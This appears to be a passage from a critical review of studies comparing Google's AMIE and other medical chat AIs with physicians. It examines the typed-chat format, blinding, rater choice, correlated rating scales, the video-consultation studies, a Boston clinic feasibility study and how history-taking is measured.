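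AMIE wrote more than the physicians, but both had a similar number of exchanges with patients, and patients wrote a similar number of words to each. AMIE also diagnosed about as well from the physicians' transcripts as from its own. This suggests that typing limited what the physicians told patients more than what they learned from them. If so, typing would have lowered the physicians' scores most on explanation and empathy, which are central to the claim that AMIE communicates better.

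The *Peer Review File*, which Nature published alongside the paper, contains reports from two referees, one of whom, Peter Szolovits, doubted that taking turns to type would be natural for patients either. He pointed out that a doctor on video can watch a patient move or see that they are in pain. The authors replied that text was the most natural medium for a system like AMIE and that it made a blinded, randomised study possible, since a physician's voice or face would have identified them at once.

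The reply is fair, but it limits what the study can show. Typed chat is the right test for a clinic deciding whether an AI or a physician should answer patients in chat, although the physicians tested should be ones who do this work regularly. It is a weaker test of whether an AI communicates as well as physicians do in general, because typing hides much of the physicians' skill.

One way to measure the effect of typed chat is to have physicians consult both in writing and aloud. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) did this in a pilot, in which AMIE and physicians each saw 20 cases by text, 20 by audio and 20 by video. The main study, with 100 different scenarios, had a text arm for AMIE but not for the physicians.

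### Could the raters tell which was which?

The researchers call the study double-blind because neither the actors nor the specialists were told who had conducted each consultation. But the chest pain transcripts are easy to tell apart. The physician misspells "high" and types "so" for "some", while AMIE writes in complete paragraphs, sometimes puts words in capitals for emphasis, and thanks the patient for her clear description.

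Szolovits suggested that the authors had missed an opportunity by not asking the actors whether they thought they were talking to a physician or to AMIE. The authors answered that they aimed to assess AMIE's consultations, not whether it could pass for a human. They had added delays to AMIE's replies to help disguise it, but expected that the actors could often have told the difference if asked.

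That is a substantial concession, because raters who recognise the AI may let their opinions of AI affect the score. They might raise it because they are impressed that a machine can write so considerately, or lower it because the writer is a machine. The study doesn't show which reaction was more common, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

Asking the actors to guess whether they had chatted with AMIE or a physician would have helped only partly. AMIE's long, orderly replies identify it as the AI, but they are also part of what the actors are supposed to judge, so an actor who guesses correctly and gives a high score may simply have liked the replies. A stronger test would label transcripts "AI" or "physician" at random and measure how much the label changes the scores, which would isolate the effect of believing that the doctor is an AI. The scores would still reflect AMIE's style,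 and arguably they should, because patients would encounter that style too.

### Choosing the physicians, raters and patients

The physicians were qualified generalists who had not been chosen for exceptional communication. The authors first called them "expert clinicians" but changed this to "practicing generalist physicians" after the second referee objected. A system that outperforms the average of these twenty generalists may not outperform the best of them.

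The same referee asked why specialists were rating generalists. Specialists see a selected group of patients who are much more likely to have serious disease. The referee argued that generalists tend to be more patient-centred and have more experience of rating these skills in trainees. The authors said they found no published evidence that the two groups judge a patient's perspective differently. They had chosen specialists as the strictest available judges of history-taking, and since the specialists applied the same standard to AMIE and the physicians, the choice could not favour either side.

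The last step of that argument doesn't follow, because raters can apply one standard consistently and still favour the candidate whose habits resemble their own. If specialists like long lists of possible diagnoses and thorough investigation, they will favour a system that supplies both. This objection is weaker for manner, because the patient actors also preferred AMIE. But the actors had clinical training, so their preference doesn't show what ordinary patients would think.

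The referee's main criticism was that too few of the patients were free of disease. The referee wrote that well over 80% of the work of assessing new symptoms in primary care is ruling out disease. Of the 149 scenarios originally submitted, only three involved no disease: two patients whose symptoms came from caffeine or smoking, and a pregnant woman who wanted advice about flying. The referee feared that a system tested in this way could persuade large numbers of healthy people that they were seriously ill and needed tests.

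In response, the authors commissioned ten more scenarios, including a patient whose constipation had cleared up and another whose headaches had come from lack of sleep. One of the ten was a recurrence of known acid reflux, so the authors classified 12 of the final 159 cases, about 8%, as involving no disease. They also pointed out that AMIE and the physicians could recommend waiting, and that the specialists could mark them down for unnecessary referrals.

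Twelve cases are too few to settle the matter. A doctor who finds nothing wrong has to explain why no test is needed without making the patient feel foolish, which takes different skills from telling someone about a possible heart attack. AMIE tends to list several possible diseases, which might seem thorough to a patient who is ill but alarming to one who is not. The published ratings pool all the cases, so they can't show whether this happened.

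The actors were also easier to talk to than many patients. In simulations where an AI played the patient, AMIE's diagnoses became less accurate when the patient spoke poor English. The referee would recommend the paper only if this finding was published, because it matters for health equity. The simulations measured only diagnosis, not AMIE's empathy or clarity with such patients.

### Physicians who know they are being watched

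The physicians may have behaved differently because they were in a study, a possibility neither referee raised. A physician who has one simulated patient and no waiting room, and who knows a specialist will score the transcript, may ask more questions and show more kindness than at the end of a busy clinic. If so, the study would understate AMIE's lead over ordinary practice.

Other features of the study could have had the opposite effect. The patients weren't ill, so a careless consultation would harm no one. The physicians had less reason to try hard than examination candidates whose careers depended on the result, and they weren't used to consulting by typed chat.

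These influences have opposing effects, but the study provides no way to estimate their sizes, so it would be wrong to assume they cancel out. Comparing the physicians' study transcripts with recordings of their normal consultations would help, though the change of medium would complicate the comparison. The results describe how these physicians performed in these conditions and can't be used to estimate the care patients usually receive.

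### Why 30 winning scales are not 30 findings

A lead on 30 of 32 scales is weaker evidence than 30 independent results would be, because the same specialists filled in all 32 after reading the same two transcripts, and many of the scales overlap. "Showing empathy" and "responding to emotions" are close to the same question, as are "understanding" and "addressing" the patient's concerns. A specialist with a good general impression of a consultation may also rate it higher on every scale.

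A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that there are *k* scales, each an equally noisy measure of AMIE's lead. If their errors were independent, averaging them would reduce the variance (a measure of random spread) to 1/*k* of its value for a single scale. If the average correlation between the scales is *r*, the variance falls only to (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of that value. The effective number of scales is the number of independent ones that would reduce the variance by the same amount:

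effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With 32 scales and a correlation of 0.6, this gives 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.6) = 32 / 19.6, or about 1.6. The paper does not report the correlations between its scales, so 0.6 is an assumption. The table shows the results for other values.

| Average correlation | Effective number from 32 specialist scales | Effective number from 26 actor scales |
|---|---|---|
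| 0 | 32 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a weak correlation sharply reduces the effective number of scales. At a correlation of 0.6, that number could never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however many scales the researchers added.

This doesn't mean AMIE's lead is a fluke, because the evidence for it comes mainly from the 159 cases, each of which provided a fresh comparison. The formula concerns how much the extra scales add to one another. If the correlations are high, the specialists' results support one or two broad conclusions, such as that they preferred AMIE's consultations overall, rather than thirty separate ones about thirty skills. The researchers adjusted their significance tests for the number of scales, but this limits false positives and doesn't make overlapping questions distinct.

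The consultations are also not fully independent, because twenty physicians conducted all 159, or about eight each, and a physician who is curt with one patient will probably be curt with the next. If the correlation between consultations by the same physician were 0.2, which is again an assumption, the same formula would make eight consultations equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.2), or about 3.3, independent ones, and all 159 equivalent to about 66. The researchers used a test that treats every pair of consultations as independent, so the results are probably somewhat less certain than the p-values suggest. This is a bigger problem for scales with a narrow lead than for clarity, where the gap was large.

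### Later versions of AMIE

In the closest successor, *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025), patients could send images during the chat. The study compared AMIE with 19 physicians in 105 scenarios built around photographs of skin conditions, heart tracings and medical documents. This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer Google model.

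Eighteen specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 29 of the 32 scales that did not concern the images. These scales again covered diagnosis and management as well as conduct. The patient actors also preferred AMIE for politeness, listening, explaining, involving them in decisions, honesty, rapport and empathy. They thought it was better at explaining what the images showed and answering questions about them, and they were more willing to return to it for another consultation.

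AMIE kept its lead with a different model and in a more demanding kind of chat. But Saab and colleagues kept the typed format, the specialist raters and many of the same scales, so the two studies could agree because they share a bias. Their statistical model accounted for differences in difficulty between scenarios, but not for differences between individual physicians.

A single chat also can't show whether a doctor remembers what the patient said last time or notices that a treatment isn't working. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Nature, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 physicians in 100 multi-visit scenarios. The preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), describes three typed visits per scenario, with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment emerging over time. Actors and specialists rated communication after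 every visit. Repeated visits bring the test closer to general practice, where much of a patient's trust depends on continuity. They also give raters more chances to recognise AMIE's style, so blinding is likely to weaken as the visits go on.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) changed the control groups. One consisted of primary care physicians with less than five years' experience, and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. AMIE talked to the patient under guardrails that limited its role, and a supervising physician then edited and approved the resulting note and message to the patient. Both control groups worked under the same guardrails.

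Giving everyone the same rules is fair in one sense, since a clinician free to advise the patient would be doing a different job. But the researchers designed the arrangement around an AI that needs supervision, and qualified physicians don't normally consult this way. Ratings from such a study can help a clinic decide who should conduct supervised intake interviews by chat, but they can't show how AMIE compares with an experienced physician who takes the history, explains the diagnosis and remains responsible for the patient.

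### Who ran and paid for the studies

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the 2025 study. All its authors were Alphabet employees, and the paper states that they may own the company's stock. The team that built AMIE also chose the scales, wrote the rating instructions and analysed the results. AMIE's developers also ran the later typed-chat studies, so those are not independent replications.

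The 2025 study had some outside checks. The two OSCE laboratories chose most of the cases, and outside specialists and actors supplied the ratings. Nature's referees could try the system, and their criticism led to the additional raters and the cases without disease. These checks make it less likely that the developers favoured their own system when scoring it. They offer less protection against choices made before the scoring, such as using typed chat and giving the physicians only two practice sessions.

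Google has not released AMIE's code or weights (the learned values that determine how the model behaves) because it considers unmonitored medical use unsafe. Outside researchers therefore can't rerun the 2025 system, but they could repeat the study with another model, since the 14 UK cases are public and the others are available from the authors on request.

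## Repeating the comparison over video and with real patients

Most physicians are more used to talking to patients than typing to them, so AMIE's lead in typed chat might disappear once the physicians can speak. Google's researchers tested this twice in 2026, with two different systems. In the first study, published in May, the physicians did better than the AI. In the second, published in August, physician evaluators rated the AI higher than the physicians, while the patient actors rated them almost equally. In another study, real patients at a Boston clinic typed to AMIE before seeing a doctor.

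In both video studies, the doctor could see and hear the patient, but the patient heard only a voice. Neither AI system had a face, so the researchers hid the physicians' faces too. The physicians could again speak to the patient and see them, but they still couldn't use eye contact or a sympathetic expression to put the patient at ease.

### AI co-clinician against three physicians

Shah and colleagues built AI co-clinician from two agents that run on Google's Gemini models. The Talker converses with the patient. The Clinical Planner tracks what the patient has said, which diagnoses remain possible and what is left to ask, and sends the Talker instructions.

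Ten residents played the patients, and in each case the patient met four "doctors": the full system, the same system without its Planner, GPT-Realtime and a physician. There were twenty cases, and a second resident repeated ten of them, which made thirty consultations for each kind of doctor and 120 in all. Three fully trained physicians from two academic medical centres shared the physician consultations. They didn't know the diagnoses, but they knew they were being compared with AI. The resident who played the patient also scored each call as soon as it ended.

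The physicians' average was higher on every general scale in the published table, though some of the differences weren't statistically significant. The AI came closest on the management plan (82% against 90%) and on explaining things in a professional manner (90% against 99%). The gaps were among the largest for empathy (72.5% against 92.5%) and for confirming what the patient had understood (64% against 92.5%). On the original five-point scale, the residents' average empathy ratings work out at about 3.9 for the AI and 4.7 for the physicians.

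Results on the case checklists were similar, with the AI averaging 69% and the physicians 85%. Each checklist had seven parts, giving 140 comparisons across the twenty cases. The physicians scored higher in 72 of these, the AI in 19, and they tied in 49. Triage was the only part on which their averages were equal.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless describe the AI as "statistically non-inferior" in communication and counselling, where it scored 75% and the physicians 91.67%. The paper gives no margin for an acceptable deficit, and the only statistical methods it describes are regressions that test for a difference. As in the typed-chat study of AMIE, "non-inferior" seems to mean only that the difference was not statistically significant.

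The label is based on little data. The scores are consistent with a checklist that had one two-point communication item per case, on which the AI earned 45 of a possible 60 points and the physicians earned 55. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, treating the two groups as independent, puts the AI's deficit between about 1 and 32 percentage points. Under a margin wide enough to cover that range, a system that scored 60% would be acceptable even if physicians scored 92%. If anything, these figures suggest that the AI communicated worse than the physicians.

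The version without the Planner scored only 59% for empathy, about the same as GPT-Realtime, even though the Talker is the part responsible for rapport. The actors said this version tended to hold shorter consultations and leave most of the diagnostic work to an in-person doctor. They may have felt that it didn't care much about them because it was quick to send them elsewhere. If so, their empathy ratings reflected how thorough it was as well as how kindly it spoke.

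### AMIE against ten physicians

The August study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, tested a version of AMIE with three agents. The Perception Agent monitors the call's video and audio and records observations about the patient, such as a cough early in the call. The other two, the Talker and the Planner, do much the same jobs as in AI co-clinician, but the Talker no longer waits for the Planner to finish before replying.

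Fifteen professional actors, aged 20 to 75, played the patients in 100 scenarios. Each scenario had three consultations, one with AMIE by video, one with AMIE by text and one with a physician by video. Ten US primary care physicians conducted the physician consultations. They had one to nine years of experience after residency, and the researchers selected them partly for their experience in urgent care or telemedicine.

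Another twenty primary care physicians, averaging 15 years' experience, evaluated the consultations. This answered one objection to the typed-chat study, that specialists had been judging generalists. The same evaluator scored all three consultations in a case, using general scales and a 20-point checklist. The researchers also included patients whose complaint had gone away, two in each of five areas of medicine, which partly answered the objection that too many of the earlier patients were ill.

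The evaluators gave AMIE 83% on the checklists and the physicians 68%. AMIE also led on the history-taking part, by 86% to 78%, and on the general scale for empathy, by 82% to 71%. Its consultations averaged 8.9 minutes and the physicians' 9.3, so longer consultations don't explain its higher scores.

Much of AMIE's lead on the checklist came from looking at and examining the patient on camera, where AMIE scored 74% and the physicians 47%. The published example checklist gives this part 4 of the 20 points, and the same weights reproduce both overall scores. With those weights, this part accounts for more than a third of AMIE's lead of 15 percentage points, which would fall to about 12 without it. The researchers suggest that the physicians were following their habits from the clinic, where they would examine a patient in person later. They also say it's unclear whether all these examinations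 are worth the patient's time, though this doesn't affect AMIE's lead in communication and history-taking.

The patient actors were much less impressed with AMIE than the evaluators were. In the typed-chat study, actors had rated AMIE significantly higher than the physicians on 25 of 26 scales. Over video, actors using the same scales rated it significantly higher on only two, assessing the patient's condition and explaining it. They gave AMIE 76% for empathy and the physicians 69%, which wasn't a significant difference, and gave both 87% for listening.

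The study's results don't establish the claim in its abstract that the actors preferred the physicians for rapport and partnership building. The physicians scored 82% for rapport and AMIE 81%. For partnership the scores were 74% and 66%, and for taking an interest in the patient as a person they were 77% and 67%. The last two gaps are large enough to matter if they are real, but none of the three was statistically significant, as the researchers acknowledge for rapport and partnership in the results section.

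Interviews with seven of the actors give the claim some support. They described physicians as the "gold standard" for human connection, and missed the small talk and natural rhythm of a conversation with a person. AMIE's silences made some of them wonder whether the call had dropped. But they also found its empathy more consistent from one consultation to the next than the physicians', and they didn't feel hurried. The manager of the laboratory that ran the simulated consultations conducted the interviews.

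AMIE's empathy scores also don't mean that it was good at reading faces and voices. In separate automated tests, it scored only 29% on recognising a patient's emotional state and whether their expression matched their mood. Evaluators could still reward it for responding kindly to what a patient said, but it might have missed the fear of a patient who insisted she was fine.

### How much of the typed-chat lead came from typing?

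The August study also allows a comparison between typed AMIE and physicians on video. The actors gave AMIE 70% for empathy and the physicians 69%. AMIE got 76% for putting them at ease and 66% for rapport, while the physicians got 82% for both. The researchers report no significance tests for this pairing, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Still, AMIE no longer had the broad lead with actors that it had when physicians also had to type.

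The evaluators' scores changed less. They rated typed AMIE higher than the physicians on video for empathy (79% to 71%) and on the checklists as a whole (75% to 68%). By the actors' ratings, then, most of AMIE's advantage depended on making the physicians type, but by the evaluators' ratings, a good part of it remained when the physicians used video.

Only the pilot directly compares physicians who typed with physicians who spoke. Three different physicians took each of its twenty cases, one by text, one by audio and one by video, so no physician met the same patient twice. Gemini 3 Flash, another Google model, scored the transcripts and the notes written afterwards.

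| Checklist score in the pilot | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, overall | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| Physicians, history-taking | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Physicians, communication | 72.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| AMIE, overall | 72.4% | 73.7% | 79.7% |
| AMIE, history-taking | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| AMIE, communication | 95.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |

With audio, the physicians scored 20 points higher on history-taking than they had when typing, which brought them level with AMIE. Typing therefore seems to have handicapped them, and the typed-chat study probably exaggerated AMIE's lead in history-taking. The physicians' communication scores in the pilot hardly changed between text and speech, although evidence from the typed-chat study had suggested that the handicap was in what they told their patients.

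That last result may reflect the grader's limits more than the physicians' performance. A model that reads a transcript can't hear a gentle tone of voice, so it would miss much of what physicians gain by speaking. With twenty cases, the margins of error are also wide. The 95% confidence interval for the physicians' communication score over video ran from 52.5% to 90%.

### Why the two video studies disagree

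The table compares the main results. In the co-clinician study, the residents who played the patients gave all the scores. In the AMIE study, the evaluators gave all of them except the actors' rating of empathy.

| Measure | AI co-clinician | Physicians in that study | AMIE by video | Physicians in that study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case checklist, total | 68.8% | 85.3% | 83% | 68% |
| History-taking (checklist) | 80.0% | 93.4% | 86% | 78% |
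| Communication (checklist) | 75.0% | 91.7% | 85% | 68% |
| Explaining clearly (general scale) | 83.3% | 95.8% | 94% | 77% |
| Empathy, rated by actors | 72.5% | 92.5% | 76% | 69% |
| Empathy, rated by evaluators | No evaluators | No evaluators | 82% | 71% |

On the checklist totals, the AI went from about 17 points behind the physicians in the first study to 15 ahead in the second. The AI's score was 14 points higher in the second study, and the physicians' was 17 points lower. The studies used different cases and checklists, so these differences can't show how much each side changed. But since the physicians also scored lower, a better AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

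The AI almost certainly improved. AMIE ran on newer Gemini models, and its developers used the twenty co-clinician cases for practice, concentrating on faster replies, fuller histories and more active examination. They also ran the co-clinician design with an updated model in simulated consultations, where it took an average of 21.4 seconds to respond, compared with 2.6 for AMIE. The delays in the original co-clinician study may have been different, but if they were close to that long, they would have hurt the co-clinician's empathy scores, because patients who have just said they are frightened don't want to wait twenty seconds for an answer.

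The two studies also used different physicians. The three in the co-clinician study worked at the two academic centres whose staff had written the cases and checklists, so they may have shared the case writers' ideas about what a good consultation included. Shah and colleagues warn that they represent a narrow sample. The ten in the AMIE study averaged less than five years' experience, which may have made them less polished, although the researchers describe them as broadly representative of US primary care physicians.

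The residents who rated consultations in the co-clinician study came from the same two centres as the physicians and knew when they were speaking to a physician, so they might well have hesitated to give a senior colleague a low mark for empathy. The AMIE study used different people as patients and evaluators, and nobody told the evaluators who had conducted each consultation. But this blinding was weak, because AMIE's synthetic voice was easy to distinguish from a person's.

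The choice of rater can explain only part of the reversal. In the patient actors' ratings alone, the physicians' 20-point lead for empathy in the first study still became a 7-point deficit in the second, though that deficit wasn't statistically significant. The hidden faces can't explain any of the reversal, since both studies had them.

Both studies used few physicians, who averaged about ten consultations each, so the results are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent consultations. If the correlation between consultations by the same physician were 0.2, the value assumed earlier for the typed-chat study, the thirty human consultations in the co-clinician study would be equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and the hundred in the AMIE study to about 36. With only three physicians in the co-clinician study, one who was unusually warm could raise the human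 average considerably.

The August study is the better guide to what current systems can do, because it had more cases, more physicians and separate evaluators. The May study is still a useful warning that the result depends on which physicians take part. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to give both systems and both groups of physicians the same cases and have the same people score them.

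### Real patients at a Boston clinic

Actors can't show how AMIE behaves toward people who are worried about their own health. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with patients who had booked urgent care appointments at a large primary care practice in Boston. Up to five days before the visit, each patient had a typed chat with AMIE, which took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The researchers then sent the doctor a transcript and summary.

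The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, which ran from April to November 2025. Of the patients who consented, 114 began a chat with AMIE and 100 completed one. Two of those 100 didn't have their appointment as planned, which left 98 for the analysis.

These 98 patients were unrepresentative of the clinic's patients as a whole. Each had a single complaint, spoke English as their main language and had a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits in this period, but the participants tended to be younger. The study therefore left out many conversations in which a doctor's manner matters most, such as those with suicidal patients, and many of the people who would find a chatbot hardest to use.

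A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if the patient became distressed, if someone was at risk of harm, or if the patient asked. No supervisor had to stop a chat, but with 100 completed chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Supervisors made remarks to patients three times, once to correct AMIE, which had told a patient that a past operation was still to come.

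After the chat, the supervisor talked to the patient, dealt with any concerns and corrected any errors. The patient filled in the questionnaire about AMIE only after this conversation, so some of the goodwill in the answers may be due to the supervisor. For example, a patient confused by the chat might have felt reassured before answering.

### How patients and evaluators rated AMIE

The patients answered the GMCPQ, the PACES questions on concerns and welfare, and the PCCBP questions on the relationship. Most gave favourable ratings on nearly every question. The highest ratings were for politeness, putting them at ease, listening, and explaining their condition and treatment. Ratings were lower for involving them in decisions and providing treatment, which the researchers had told AMIE to leave to the doctor.

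Eight physicians evaluated the chats, with three assigned to each. They rated AMIE favourably in nearly all cases, and the few unfavourable ratings concerned gaps in the histories it took. The evaluators were not independent, since all eight were among the paper's authors. Some had supervised chats, though never the ones they scored. They also knew they were rating AMIE, since it had conducted all the conversations.

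Patients and evaluators answered four of the same PACES questions, about understanding the patient's concerns, addressing them, showing empathy and protecting the patient's welfare. The evaluators gave higher ratings than the patients on all four. Brodeur and colleagues found that the patients' ratings were lower than those from actors in earlier AMIE studies, even though the clinic used a newer model.

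The most striking difference was in trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt AMIE would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half felt it was honest and trustworthy. Many chose the middle of the scale, and fewer than 10% gave an unfavourable rating on any GMCPQ question, so the rest were more often uncertain than distrustful. In interviews, patients said they wanted to know more about where their data went and what safeguards the system had.

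Still, the experience seems to have improved their opinion of AI. Their scores on a general questionnaire about attitudes to AI rose after the chat and stayed higher after they saw the doctor. The study had no comparison group, so it's hard to say how much of this was due to AMIE. The attention of a friendly supervisor or the novelty of the study could have contributed.

### Why actors and patients might disagree

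An actor playing a man with chest pain has no medical record that could leak and won't come to harm if the advice is wrong. To answer the questions about confidentiality and honesty, the actor has to imagine a risk that a patient really faces. It makes sense that the largest difference between simulation and the clinic appears in the answers to those questions.

Actors also know from the script what worries the character. A real patient's main worry may be something they never mention or only half recognise. A reply can address everything the patient typed and still leave them feeling that it missed the point, yet an evaluator reading the transcript would have no reason to score the reply lower.

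The ratings may also depend on whom AMIE is compared with. In the earlier studies, each actor met both AMIE and a physician in the same case. If the physician was abrupt, AMIE would seem kinder by contrast. The Boston patients met only AMIE before they rated it, and probably judged it against their own doctor or their idea of a good one.

Patients may also behave differently with an AI. The AMIE video paper cites an experiment by Reis and colleagues (2026) in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were writing to a chatbot rather than a physician. An actor with a fixed script will give much the same facts to either, so simulations could miss this problem.

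The Boston ratings reflect more than AMIE's manner. Patients and physicians often disagree about how a consultation went, even when a human doctor conducted it, and Brodeur and colleagues cite a review that found little correlation between their views. Patients might also have given a human doctor lower marks than actors would. The Boston results are a reason to doubt that an actor's rating predicts a patient's, but they don't show that AMIE's lead over physicians would disappear with real patients.

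### The comparison that the Boston study lacks

The study compared AMIE with the clinic's own doctors only on diagnoses and plans. Evaluators who weren't told which were AMIE's rated the two sets similar in overall quality, although the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. Nobody scored how the doctors spoke to the same patients, so the study can't show that AMIE matched their conduct.

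Giving the patients the same questionnaire again after the appointment would have helped, but it wouldn't have made the comparison fair. By then the doctor could have read the history AMIE took, and the patient had already practised telling their story. In interviews, the doctors said this preparation let them build rapport more quickly and spend more of the visit on counselling, so any rating of their manner would have partly reflected AMIE's help.

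AMIE and the doctor also had different tasks. AMIE had no time limit comparable to a clinic appointment and could leave treatment and difficult decisions to someone else, while the doctor had to examine the patient, settle on a plan and take responsibility for it. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar patients to the same kind of conversation with either AMIE or a physician, and ask both groups the same questions before anyone else spoke to them.

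In the study, selected patients with ordinary urgent complaints were willing to talk to AMIE, mostly thought well of the conversation, and came to no apparent harm while a physician watched. These results are a reasonable basis for a larger trial, but they provide little evidence of how AMIE would treat patients with nobody watching.

### Other studies with patients

Several other studies have measured communication with real patients, but most tested whether an AI helps patients and physicians talk to each other. Brodeur and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Tao and colleagues (2026), in which patients gave their history to a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The chatbot made consultations more efficient and improved patients' sense that their care was coordinated. A well-designed form might provide some of these benefits too, and the trial's results don't show how the chatbot's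 manner compares with a physician's.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave some patients access to a chatbot and then surveyed both patients and physicians about the consultation. The physicians' answers were mixed. In the two versions of the analysis, a physician whose patients had all used the chatbot would be about 21 or 22 percentage points less likely to call a patient "very compliant" than one whose patients had not. The estimated gains in how smoothly communication went were only 1 and 6 points, and neither was significant. Patients may have described their symptoms more clearly, but that result was significant in only one version.

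Less compliance isn't necessarily bad. A patient who has read about the alternatives may have good reasons to question the doctor's plan, and a physician could mistake this for being difficult. But it shows why a pleasant conversation with an AI shouldn't count as a success in itself, since it may create expectations that whoever the patient talks to next has to deal with.

In October, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reported a larger trial, offered online to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. The trial randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots: a control with minimal instructions and two versions designed to prepare people for a medical appointment. Independent clinicians rated the conversations, and participants completed a survey straight afterwards.

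Participants who used the specially designed versions more often felt prepared for their appointment, confident about what to ask and satisfied with the tool. The clinicians found those conversations more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's circumstances, and safety was similarly high in all groups. Because the participants were randomised, this is better evidence than the Boston study that a chatbot's design affects how people experience it. But all three groups talked to an AI, so the study can't show whether a physician would have prepared them better, and participants who felt prepared didn't necessarily have better appointments.

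Some deployed systems have physicians check the conversation as it happens. A physician must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, within 15 minutes. Brodeur and colleagues report that physicians strongly approved of the quality of Mo's conversations. The evaluators of AMIE in Boston had a similar view, and both assessments have the same weakness, because physicians who approve of a reply don't know how the patient felt on receiving it.

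Google and Included Health, a US telemedicine provider, are running a randomised study of conversational AI in routine care. It was announced in February 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026). Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* presents it as the next step after the Boston clinic study. It was still running when Google presented its research on the video version of AMIE in August, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. Random assignment could provide the comparison missing from the Boston study, but only if patients rate the AI and the physicians on the same questions about how they were treated.

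## Measuring history-taking

Researchers can score a history by asking a rater how thorough the questioning looked, counting the important facts the interviewer obtained, or checking whether the history led to the right diagnosis. They can get different results from each, and some of the conflicting claims about how well AI takes a history come from studies that used different measures.

AMIE's high marks for history-taking in typed chat came from raters' impressions. On the PACES scales its developers adapted, a 5 means the doctor elicited the history in a "thorough, systematic, fluent and professional manner", and a 1 means the questioning appeared unsystematic and unpractised. These descriptions mostly concern how the questioning looked, although the specialist raters knew the diagnosis and could penalise omissions.

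### A worked case of back pain

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man has had low back pain for ten days. He has cauda equina syndrome, in which something, often a slipped disc, presses on the nerves at the base of the spine. Without urgent surgery, he could permanently lose control of his bladder and bowels. The pain runs down both legs, which have become weak. The skin between his legs has gone numb, and since yesterday he has had trouble urinating. He is too embarrassed to mention these last two symptoms unless someone asks.

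The first doctor asks 24 questions in an orderly fifteen-minute interview, diagnoses ordinary sciatica and recommends painkillers. The second hears that the pain runs down both legs, asks five more questions in three minutes, and sends the patient to hospital for an emergency scan.

| Fact on the checklist | Long interview | Short interview |
|---|---|---|
| When and how the pain began | Yes | Yes |
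| Where it is and where it spreads | Yes | Yes |
| What makes it better or worse | Yes | No |
| Past illnesses, including cancer | Yes | No |
| Medicines | Yes | No |
| Family history | Yes | No |
| His work and what he fears | Yes | No |
| Weakness in the legs | No | Yes |
| Numbness between the legs | No | Yes |
| Bladder and bowel control | No | Yes |
| Total | 7 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 |

A rater judging by appearances might give the long interview 5 out of 5 and the short one 2. The long interview also scores higher on the checklist, though by a smaller margin, but only the short one led to the right diagnosis. If the last three checklist items were worth three points each, the short interview would score higher, with 11 points out of 16 to the long interview's 7.

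The short interview led to the right diagnosis but wasn't a good history, because the second doctor never asked about the man's medicines. The man takes a blood thinner, which the surgeon needs to know about before operating.

Scoring by diagnosis also mixes two skills, gathering information and interpreting it, because a gifted diagnostician may reach the right answer from a poor history. To separate these skills, researchers can have the same diagnostician interpret histories taken by different people.

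### Swapping AMIE's and the physicians' transcripts

For each of the 159 cases in the typed-chat study, AMIE's developers had it write two ranked lists of diagnoses, one from its own conversation and one from the physician's. Med-PaLM 2 then judged whether the correct diagnosis came first, in the top two, and so on up to the top ten. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports that the two sets of lists did not differ significantly in accuracy at any of these cutoffs. Both were significantly more accurate than the lists the physicians had written from their own conversations.

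The developers also cut the conversations short at various points and had AMIE diagnose from what was left. The first ten turns contained enough for an accurate list of possible diagnoses, whether AMIE or a physician had asked the questions, and neither side's conversations were significantly more informative at any length. Since patients had also written about as much to AMIE as to the physicians, the developers concluded that the two were about equally good at obtaining information and that AMIE was better at interpreting it.

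The actors may have made AMIE and the physicians look more alike than they were. In the published chest pain case, AMIE asked the patient only to describe the pain, but the actor also volunteered that the heaviness had spread down her left arm and that the pain had eased after about 20 minutes. When patients volunteer this much, a mediocre interviewer can learn almost as much as a good one. The paper also doesn't report the reverse swap, in which physicians would diagnose from AMIE's transcripts. That test would have shown whether AMIE's histories helped a human reader.

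AMIE's longer lists of diagnoses also complicate the conclusion about interpretation. AMIE listed ten diagnoses and the physicians 5.4 on average, so AMIE had more chances to include the right one. When Med-PaLM 2 graded the lists, AMIE's lead over the physicians' own lists was significant only if at least the top four diagnoses counted. But the specialists found AMIE significantly more accurate even on the first diagnosis alone, so longer lists can't fully explain its lead.

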